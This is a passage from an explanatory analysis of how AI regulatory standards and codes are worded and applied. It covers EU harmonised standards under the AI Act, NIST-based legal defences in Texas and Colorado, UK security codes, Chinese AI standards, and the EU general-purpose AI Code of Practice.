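Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system that includes "a strategy for regulatory compliance". The Act specifies little about what such a strategy should contain.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC to supply details of this kind in May 2023, before the Act was final. It replaced that request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. The quality management standard has to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 17. The two bodies missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which was about ten weeks after the decision.

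JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafted the standard and turned Article 17's requirement for a compliance strategy into clause 4.4.1: "The provider shall determine a strategy for compliance with regulatory requirements". The provider must document the strategy, which must have at least five elements, including compliance with the essential requirements and a strategy for managing data. Standards bodies sell the finished standard, EN 18286:2026. The free text is the draft that CEN issued for comment in October 2025, and the final wording may differ.

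Seven European Commission officials are observers on JTC 21. They explain the Act to the experts and comment on drafts, but they don't write clauses or vote. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate the work. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

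A public enquiry follows drafting, and anyone affected can comment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the enquiry on the quality management draft ended in January 2026.

The Commission also has to assess the standard. For other laws it can use outside consultants, but for the AI Act it chose its own AI Office, with help from its research centre. The officials use a checklist written for the consultants. In a trial run in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

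An advantage of in-house assessment is that officials who attend the meetings can catch a bad clause early. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that late rejections were common when it relied on consultants. But the Commission now requests the standards, advises on the drafts, is concerned about delays and decides whether the result is good enough. An outside consultant would have less reason to be lenient with a late standard. There is no evidence that officials were lenient with this one, and the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found that AI standards get a "meaningful substantive review" before approval.

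The Commission then cited EN 18286 in an implementing decision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), this citation brought the standard into force on 14 October. The Commission holds that a harmonised standard has no legal effect before it is cited. The wording of clause 4.4.1 therefore gained its effect under the Act that day, three months after the standards bodies had finished work on it.

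### What the presumption changes

Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to make its own case that it meets the Act. If it follows one, it benefits from a presumption of conformity, and the European Commission's published answers on AI standards explain that public authorities then have to disprove conformity. An authority could do so by showing, for example, that the provider did not follow the standard or that the system breaches the Act anyway.

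The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. This causes some difficulty for EN 18286, which addresses Article 17, a duty on the provider's organisation. The Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption in Article 40 as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the essential requirements for the AI system itself. A regulator's lawyer could therefore argue that the presumption has a weaker legal basis for Article 17. The Commission evidently thinks that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17 too, because it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose before rejecting it.

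This argument doesn't need to be settled yet, because legislators postponed Article 17, along with other duties, in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, which is 16 months later than planned. They apply from August 2028 to AI that is part of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

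EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard that the Commission had cited by early December 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), which reports the Commission's announcement on 19 October, calls EN 18286 the first. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft open for comment in mid-2026 ("pr" marks a draft). Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the remaining standards by the end of 2026, and that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight from a successful enquiry vote to publication. Skipping the later vote saves time, but national bodies lose that chance to object to a vague clause. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it if the work runs much later.

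### How Annex ZA links clauses to the law

Citing a standard in the Official Journal doesn't give every "shall" in it the same legal effect. Each harmonised standard has an annex, usually Annex ZA, with a table that matches the law's requirements to the clauses that cover them. In its standardisation request, the Commission requires drafters to separate the clauses a provider needs for legal compliance from those it doesn't need. In *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, CEN-CENELEC tells committees to leave clauses out of the annex if they deal with matters the law doesn't cover.

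The table below matches some clauses of the October 2025 draft to Article 17 by subject. The official annex may divide them differently.

| Subject in Article 17 | Clause in the draft | What a provider gains by meeting the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 | Presumption for this part of Article 17 |
| Data management | 8.5 | Presumption for this part of Article 17 |
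| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Presumption for this part of Article 17 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | Presumption for this part of Article 17 |
| None obvious | 8.6, environmental sustainability | Probably only conformity with the standard |

A provider that ignored a "shall" in clause 8.6 could not claim to conform to the whole standard. But Article 40 also covers conformity with parts of a standard, so the provider could probably keep the presumption of conformity for the clauses it had met.

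Annex ZA is itself informative, but a lawyer needs it to work out which nonconformities matter under the Act.

The annex also gives drafters a strong reason to prefer "shall". If a standard covered one of the Act's requirements only with a "should", a provider could ignore the advice, still conform to the standard, and claim a presumption that it had met the requirement without having done anything to meet it. CEN-CENELEC therefore require a clause to address clearly any legal requirement that the annex lists as covered, and in practice that clause has to contain a "shall".

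If a standard covers only part of a legal requirement, Annex ZA must state what is missing. It must also explain any definition that differs from the Act's and state that the Act's definition prevails. This resolves most of the concern about the standards using "can" where the Act uses "may". The quality management draft also includes a note that "can" expresses a possibility and that not every AI system is able to adapt after deployment.

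Under the Commission's request, a clause that only refers the reader to a second standard also may not be presented as covering the legal requirements addressed there. CEN-CENELEC normally want dated references, so that a revision of the cited document can't change what gives a presumption of conformity under the citing standard without a new assessment.

### The tests for wording

The presumption would be worth too much if a provider could earn it by meeting an empty clause. CEN-CENELEC's guidance and the Commission's checklist contain several tests that should prevent this:

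- The standard has to contain objectively verifiable requirements and test methods, with the same ban on phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as in ISO standards.
- It must not leave room for arbitrary choices or allow its users "to decide on the specification". CEN-CENELEC treat the latter as a way of contradicting EU law.
- Tests should be reproducible, so that a second tester would get the same result.
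- It must not repeat the law's requirements as if they were its own.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of a product. They should not concern a company, its competence or its resources.

The ban on repeating the law in standards matters because the Act uses some broad terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators can use that word because authorities and courts will interpret it later. If a standard also required only "appropriate" accuracy, a provider could declare its own accuracy appropriate and claim the presumption of conformity on that basis.

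But the Commission's request is looser than these tests. It allows "process-based" specifications, which set out the steps a provider should take without fixing the result. The Commission asks for objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable". On accuracy, it wants standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their own metrics and levels, so providers would set the criteria for meeting the requirement.

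The last test on the list fits AI standards badly. Most of the requirements in the freely available part of the quality management draft begin "The provider shall", and both that draft and the one on risk management have a clause on staff competence. Both drafts would fail the test if it were applied literally. But Article 17 places a duty on the provider, so a quality management standard that never mentioned the company would be useless. The Commission cited EN 18286, so it can't have applied this test literally. That was sensible, but it means citation doesn't prove that a standard passed every item on the checklist as written.

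### "The provider shall determine a strategy"

Clause 4.4.1 appears easy to verify. An auditor can ask for the strategy and check that it has the five elements and that the provider keeps it as a document. A provider that has no strategy, or whose strategy doesn't cover serious incidents, has clearly missed a requirement. But the clause doesn't set a standard of quality for the strategy, so a thin one might pass.

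Clause 4.4.3.1 gives the provider a more important choice. For each essential requirement, it "shall select" one or more of four approaches:

- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited
- common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions

The draft illustrates the last approach with a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own technical solution from an in-depth risk assessment.

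The committee has a good reason to let the user decide on the specification, although this looks like what CEN-CENELEC prohibit. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the Act lets providers comply by other means. If EN 18286 required its users to follow the other harmonised standards, any company that wanted the presumption of conformity for its quality management would lose that freedom.

The choice also gives the provider only limited protection. The maker of fall detectors can conform to EN 18286 while using its own method, and can then claim a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not a presumption that the detector is accurate or robust enough. If a regulator asks, the company has to prove that with its own evidence.

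Finally, the provider must choose approaches "that provide compliance" with the essential requirements, so an ineffective approach is not enough. An auditor can check this only by deciding whether the system complies with the Act, which is the question a standard is supposed to make easier. An auditor short of time or expertise may well check only that the provider has chosen an approach and documented it.

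The draft's definitions leave similar gaps. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the planned results, so a provider with modest plans can count as very effective. It also narrows the usual ISO definition of a requirement by removing expectations that are "generally implied", which makes it harder for an auditor to object when a provider omits something that competent providers all do but no clause mentions. But the committee redefined "quality" to mean fulfilling regulatory requirements, and it requires a provider's objectives to serve that end, so a provider can't claim quality by deliberately setting low objectives.

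People who worked on the standard regard it as an improvement for the public. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as translating the law into "practical processes which can be verified", and reports that the consumer organisation ANEC argued for clear requirements throughout the drafting. The description seems fair, but it covers only processes. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The provider of such an agent could write a complete strategy and satisfy an auditor on clause 4.4.1, yet still be unable to sell the agent lawfully once the duties apply.

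### Risk criteria without risk levels

The draft *AI Risk Management* gives providers more freedom because they set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk. Much of clause 4.4 covers how to set and update these criteria, both for each residual risk (the risk that remains after the provider has added safeguards) and for all residual risks together.

Suppose two companies sell software that watches students during online exams and flags possible cheating. One accepts a false alarm for one honest student in 1,000, and the other accepts one in 50. At those rates, if 100,000 honest students sit exams under each system, the first wrongly flags about 100 and the second about 2,000. Both companies have set a numerical criterion and can test against it and record the result.

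The draft also defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can show how often the software is wrong, and perhaps how much a false accusation harms a student. But measurement alone can't determine how many false accusations are acceptable. The second company might argue that few of the 2,000 students are harmed because a teacher reviews every flag.

The first argument for the draft is that the same standard has to work for exam software, hiring tools and systems that help run a power grid, and a single acceptable error rate would not make sense for all of them. The Act also treats risk management as a continuous process, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable but does not set an acceptable level. A committee that fixed levels would be making political decisions that legislators had avoided.

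Like prEN 18228, the medical device risk management standard ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels itself. The Commission has cited the European version of ISO 14971 under the EU's medical device law. This precedent makes it unlikely that prEN 18228 will fail its assessment just because it sets no levels.

The history of that standard also supports the critics. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, published when an older law on medical devices applied, included annexes listing points on which the standard gave manufacturers more freedom than the law did. For example, the standard let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable, but the law required them to reduce risks as far as possible. A manufacturer therefore could not use the standard to justify leaving a risk alone because it met the company's own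 criterion.

The AI Act could cause the same conflict. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development. If the second exam company could cheaply cut its false alarms to one in 1,000, its limit of one in 50 would not excuse it from doing so. The draft supports the same conclusion because it tells providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning what people in the field currently accept as good practice. The first company's product would be useful evidence of that practice, though one competitor may not be enough to establish it.

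The critics' point is therefore strongest against the presumption. When a company sets its own limit, others at least have a number to challenge. But if meeting that limit also creates a presumption that the company has satisfied Article 9, a student or regulator must rebut the presumption before they can hold a lax limit against the company. The seriousness of this problem depends on the wording of Annex ZA on clause 4.4. Most of the problem would disappear if the annex made clear that meeting the company's own criterion does not by itself show that the company reduced the risk far enough.

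The Commission could also cite the standard with a restriction or refuse to cite it. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. All of these steps concern the standard as a whole, so a particular exam company would not learn from any of them that one in 50 is too many.

Standards could also set levels where the uses are similar enough. In its request, the Commission allows specifications for particular sectors and, for accuracy, asks for metrics and levels suited to certain systems "where justified". A later standard for exam software could set a maximum false alarm rate even if the general standard can't.

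### Who interprets the words, and who can read them

The Court of Justice of the EU considered the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The contract dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body.

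The Court held that it could. The standard formed part of EU law, because legislation gave it legal effects once the Commission had published its reference. The Court also limited those effects. The presumption that the stone was fit for use did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law.

The same reasoning would let a national court ask the Court of Justice what "objective criteria" means in an AI standard. The judges would probably look at the drafting rules for "shall" and "should", but they would also consider the purpose of the Act and wouldn't have to accept the committee's intended meaning. If a committee settles a disagreement by choosing a vague word, judges may later decide what it means. The presumption also wouldn't necessarily help a provider against a customer who sued under ordinary contract law.

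If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled for the groups and found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

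The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, so anyone should now be able to ask it for the final text of EN 18286 and check whether clause 4.4.1 still uses "determine".

But the Commission told the Ombudsman that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because they have no legal effect. The full draft of prEN 18228 falls outside the ruling for now, although people can comment on it during the public enquiry. The committee's reasons for choosing one verb over another may never become public. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission handled the AI standards, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent.

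## How do laws outside the EU rely on voluntary AI standards and guidance?

In the EU, a provider gets the presumption of conformity by meeting "shall" clauses that others can check. Some American states have offered legal protection to companies that follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, released in January 2023. The framework contains no requirements that a company could fail to meet, so it is hard to see how a company could prove that it has complied.

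British ministers turned three provisions of a voluntary code for connected devices into law, and Chinese regulators use a standard that is officially only a recommendation when companies register AI services. The British law covers products such as cameras and smart speakers, so its lessons apply to AI by analogy, while the American and Chinese rules cover AI directly.

### How NIST words its framework

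NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under each function NIST lists categories and subcategories, most of them worded as outcomes that an organisation has already achieved. One subcategory of "measure" is that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". It contains neither "shall" nor "should", and doesn't say who has to do the evaluating. (NIST does use "shall" in one subcategory, but only in an example of a requirement that a system might have to meet.)

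NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may choose from among the categories and subcategories. A company that skips the subcategory on bias can therefore argue that it has used the framework as NIST intended.

Even a company that applies every subcategory has a lot of freedom. One outcome is that a system's remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, but NIST does not prescribe that tolerance. It says only that organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" where no established guidelines exist. The hiring company from the earlier example could set its minimum impact ratio at 0.50, measure 0.60, and report that it had achieved the outcome.

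A companion document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024, usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile), describes 12 risks and lists more than 200 actions for managing them. Most of the actions are imperatives, such as "Devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. An imperative in an ISO test procedure states a requirement, but NIST puts its imperatives in a column headed "Suggested Action". It notes that not every action applies to everyone and leaves organisations to work out which ones apply to them.

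This freedom is useful in advice meant for banks, hospitals and start-ups, but it causes trouble when a legislature makes a legal defence depend on complying with that advice.

### The defence in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continued violation.

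A defendant may not be found liable if it discovers the violation through any of the following:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI

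Following NIST's advice is therefore not enough for a defence. The company must also have discovered the violation, and the advice matters only if the company discovered it through an internal review. A company that found the same problem by testing would not need to follow any framework. Since a good internal review normally includes some testing, many companies could probably avoid having to show substantial compliance.

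The defence also does not expressly require the company to fix what it found. A separate section bars the attorney general from suing a company that cures a violation within 60 days of notice and explains in writing how it did so. A court might be reluctant to protect a company that discovered a violation and continued it, but it would have to base a refusal on something other than the wording of the defence.

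Most of the prohibitions depend on intent, which narrows the framework's role further. A hiring model would not breach the ban on discrimination just because its impact ratio was 0.60, since under the Act a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. A company would not normally need an internal review to discover its own intention, but a review could reveal an employee's, for example if a manager had deliberately tuned a companion chatbot to encourage self-harm because the conversations kept users online.

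### What "substantially complies" could mean

Suppose the company in that example relies on its internal review. It went through the Generative AI Profile, decided that 80 of roughly 200 suggested actions applied to its chatbot, and carried out 70 of them. The ten it left out included monitoring conversations about self-harm.

The company would say that it did 70 of the 80 relevant actions, or nearly 88%. The attorney general could reply that it did only 35% of the whole list, or that the number doesn't matter because the company left out the actions most important to this violation. The last argument seems the strongest. In cases about other statutes, Texas courts have generally taken substantial compliance to mean meeting a law's essential requirements, and have excused small departures that don't defeat its purpose. But a court would struggle to apply that test to the Profile, which has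 no requirements. It would have to decide for itself which suggestions were essential for a companion chatbot.

The Act does not define the phrase or specify who has to prove it. The attorney general has to prove the violation, and the company would then probably have to prove the defence, as defendants in American civil cases usually do. The Act creates a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but none of the chapter's prohibitions mentions reasonable care. The presumption doesn't mention frameworks either, so a company would be unwise to rely on it to show that it had followed NIST's guidance.

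No court appears to have interpreted the defence, and the attorney general does not appear to have explained it. The state's best-known AI case may not clarify it, because the attorney general brought the October 2026 suit under the state's deceptive trade practices laws (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*), which are separate from the AI Act.

Because the Texas Act refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's Profile, a new Profile would change the test at once, without a vote in the Texas legislature, and the Act gives companies no time to adjust. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that version 1.0 of the main framework is under revision, and a new Profile could follow. Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches handles such changes better. It gives a defence to companies whose security programmes "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework,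 including NIST's cybersecurity framework, and allows them a year to catch up when the framework changes.

A cautious company in Texas might prefer to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 because it is internationally recognised and a certificate would at least show that an outside auditor had checked the company against its "shall" clauses. The attorney general could still argue that a management system standard isn't a risk management framework, or that the certificate didn't cover the chatbot at issue.

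The vagueness is easier to understand because the Texas legislature used the Profile in a defence, not in a duty. A law that fined companies for failing to follow "suggested actions" would invite the objection that nobody could tell what it required. A defence can't make a company liable for anything it wasn't already liable for, so legislators can be less exact. The vagueness still harms companies that spend money on the framework and can't be sure it will protect them, and it harms the public if courts accept a thick file of policies as enough.

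### Colorado's change of course

Colorado planned to give NIST's framework a larger role. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could have shown this care by running a risk management programme consistent with the framework.

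The 2024 Act also had a defence much like the one in Texas, but stricter. The company had to both discover and cure the violation. It also had to comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, regardless of how it discovered the violation. The Act expressly put the burden of proof on the company.

None of this took effect. Legislators moved the starting date from February to June 2026, and Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that a federal court stayed enforcement in April. In May the governor signed a replacement that removes the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Companies therefore no longer needed a way to prove that they had met that duty. The replacement also removes the compulsory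 risk programmes, which were aligned to NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to LawFuel.

The new law instead gives people information and rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

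The state's law department issued interim draft rules in October 2026 and kept the January date. In a covering letter, it said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber asked the department to delay the obligations or at least put the policy in the rules. Its members want more time, but it is right about the letter, which gives them much less protection than the same sentence would in a rule.

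### Three British clauses that became law

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the security of consumer devices that connect to the internet. Its 13 guidelines used both "shall" and "should". The European standards body ETSI developed the code into a technical specification in 2019 and then into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 lets ministers set security requirements for connected products. Their 2023 regulations drew on only the first three guidelines in the UK's voluntary 2018 Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security. The requirements took effect in April 2024, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

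| Subject | The 2018 code | The law since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | They "shall" be unique and not resettable to a universal factory default. | They must be unique to each product or chosen by the user. Unique passwords must not follow an easily guessed pattern, such as a simple counter. |
| Reports of security flaws | Companies "shall" provide a public point of contact, and "should" act on reported flaws in a timely manner. | Manufacturers must publish a point of contact and say when people who report a flaw will receive an acknowledgement and updates. |
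| Software updates | Updates "shall" be timely. Companies "shall" publish how long they will provide them, and why they chose that period. | Manufacturers must publish the minimum period for security updates, with an end date. |

The government had listed these three guidelines first because it expected them to improve security most in the short term. Factory passwords were an obvious target because in 2016 the Mirai malware had taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying about 60 common username and password combinations.

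The government also had evidence that voluntary advice wasn't working. Researchers at University College London looked at the manuals and support pages of 270 devices and found none that told buyers how long security updates would last.

Ease of checking probably mattered too. An inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords, or look for an end date on a website. Other guidelines, such as minimising the ways an attacker could reach a device, require an expert to judge each product.

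Even within the three guidelines, ministers kept the parts that were easiest to check. They left out the "should" on acting promptly on reported flaws and also the "shall" on timely updates. The law sets no minimum length for the update period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one, but buyers can now compare end dates before they choose.

The regulations still use the ETSI standard, but only as one way to comply. They list individual provisions by number and treat a manufacturer that meets them as having met the matching legal requirement. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, except that ministers chose the provisions themselves.

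### The British code for AI security

In January 2025 the government published a similar voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, with 13 principles. It defines its verbs more carefully than the code for devices did, and gives "shall" and "should" the same basic meanings as ISO/IEC do.

Under the code's testing clauses, developers "shall" ensure that the models and systems they release have been through security testing, but they and the companies operating the systems "should" use independent testers. A developer can therefore meet the requirement with its own staff. If ministers copied only the "shall" clauses into a law, as they mostly did with devices, they would leave out independent testing, which is more credible.

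ETSI turned the AI code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. It kept the 13 principles and the distinction between "shall" and "should", and the use of both words now follows ETSI's drafting rules. The new status makes the clauses easier to cite in contracts and laws, but it does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because EN 304 223 isn't one of the harmonised standards written for that purpose.

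Britain does not appear to have made any part of the AI code compulsory yet. If it does, a good candidate would be the clause under which developers and operators "shall" publish a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities. It closely resembles a duty that makers of connected devices already have, and an inspector could check compliance in a few minutes.

### Mandatory and recommended standards in China

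China's Standardization Law separates national standards into mandatory ones, which have the prefix GB, and recommended ones, which have the prefix GB/T. Nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails to meet a mandatory standard, but the state only encourages companies to use recommended ones. The prefix applies to the whole document, while the verbs inside work much as they do in ISO standards, with *ying* for "shall" and *yi* for "should", so a recommended standard can contain many "shall" clauses.

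GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory and has applied since September 2025. Some of its clauses are exact. For example, the height of the text in a visible label on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, or 50 pixels on an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels.

China's main standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended. It took effect in November 2025 and was developed from a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. Under the 2024 document, providers had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. They also had to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.

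Rules from 2023 require a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Those rules don't name either document, but the 2024 document told providers to assess themselves against it when they filed, and to submit the report. Application packs have also asked for a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, all of which the document told providers to prepare.

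In practice, a provider that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China has to treat much of the recommended standard as a condition of registration. How strictly officials apply each number is less clear. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, but it publishes successful applications and not its reasons for refusing others, so outsiders can't tell whether a score of 89% would lead to a refusal. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also tested companies' models themselves, so a provider could presumably meet every number in its own report and still have trouble registering.

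Applying the numerical thresholds also requires judgment. An answer counts as acceptable only if it avoids all 31 listed risks, which include discrimination and commercial misconduct but also content that offends "core socialist values". Two testers using the same 90% threshold could therefore disagree about which answers pass.

A Chinese company can also turn a "shall" in a recommended (voluntary) standard into an obligation by announcing that it follows the standard. The Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they apply, and makes them civilly liable if their products or services fall short of the technical requirements in those standards.

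### What makes a voluntary clause easy to turn into law

The British rule on passwords and the Chinese rule on label size both make clear who has to act, and an outsider can check compliance without seeing the company's internal files. Neither depends on the company's own risk assessment, and each makes sense outside the document it came from. Because the guidelines they chose could stand alone, British ministers were able to adopt only three of the thirteen, whereas OSHA had adopted whole industry documents, including their "shoulds" as well as their "shalls".

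A "shall" helps lawmakers who rely on a voluntary standard, because the people who agreed to it have already accepted that the clause should be a requirement. But the "shall" on timely updates, which ministers dropped, would have needed a specific number of days before anyone could enforce it fairly. Chinese officials could build a registration process around a recommended standard partly because it contained numbers and a list of what to submit.

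Clauses that are easy to turn into law aren't always the most useful. A requirement to publish an end date for updates is much easier to enforce than a requirement to keep a device secure, but it does less for the owner.

NIST's subcategory on bias would need the most work to become a legal duty. To apply "fairness and bias are evaluated and results are documented" to hiring models, a legislature would have to decide who does the evaluation, how often, by what measure and for which groups, and whether a bad result has consequences. It could instead leave those choices to each company and require the company to follow its own decisions, which is roughly what California's SB 53 does for the most capable AI models. Otherwise the legislature would have to write nearly all the requirements an inspector could check.

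## How are the promises in AI codes of practice interpreted?

NIST left companies to decide how much of its framework to use, but companies are usually expected to do more under a code of practice. They sign the code, and in each clause they "commit to" something or state that they "will" do it. Neither phrase is on ISO/IEC's list of verbs for requirements, so a reader used to standards might wonder whether these clauses require anything.

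How a promise is interpreted depends mostly on whether a law backs it. The EU's code for general-purpose AI supports a law that the Commission can enforce with fines, while AI companies' pledges to the White House have no such backing. The evidence here is all about AI, but no court appears to have ruled on whether a company kept either kind of promise.

### What a provider gains by signing the EU code

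The AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires these providers to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some models pose "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their providers to also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Both articles use "shall" but give little detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that supply that detail.

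*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a "voluntary tool" prepared by independent experts. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. Companies can sign individual chapters. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any.

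CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. A signatory can therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mention that presumption only for standards. The Code's objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

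A signatory mainly gains a narrower set of questions from the regulator. The law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* summarises the European Commission's guidelines, under which enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that hasn't signed has to show that it complies with the Act by "other adequate means". The Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. A company that refused to sign may therefore still have to justify its practices measure by measure. The Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding, but it expects to follow them in enforcement.

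The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code. A signatory that does not follow a measure in the Code loses its easiest way of proving compliance and has to find another. A British employer that ignores an approved code on workplace safety is in a similar position, except that British law states what a court must then conclude.

### "Commit to", "will" and "appropriate"

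The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute from the official English text, contains ten commitments. Each begins "Signatories commit to", and the measures beneath it mostly begin "Signatories will". For a company that has signed, "will" has the same function as "shall". The drafters seldom used "should" outside the recitals. One exception is Measure 7.6, under which updates to a report on a model "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time".

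The verb alone is a poor guide to how much a measure demands, because most measures combine firm duties with qualified ones and options. Three of them show the mixture:

| Measure | Firm duty | Qualified duty | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, monitoring a model after release | Take no legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who keep to listed rules. | Give an "adequate number" of evaluators "adequate free access" to the model. | Choose how to give access, for example online or on the company's premises. |
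| 7.7, sending model reports to the AI Office | Give access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. | None of importance. | Delay by up to 15 business days, if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and gets an interim report. |
| 9.3, reporting serious incidents | Send a first report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. | Meet those deadlines "save in exceptional circumstances". | Cover several similar incidents in one report. |

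Under Measure 9.3, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, counted from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. These deadlines look like the firmest duty of all, but a company that monitors its models badly will find out late or never, and Measure 3.5 asks only for "appropriate" monitoring.

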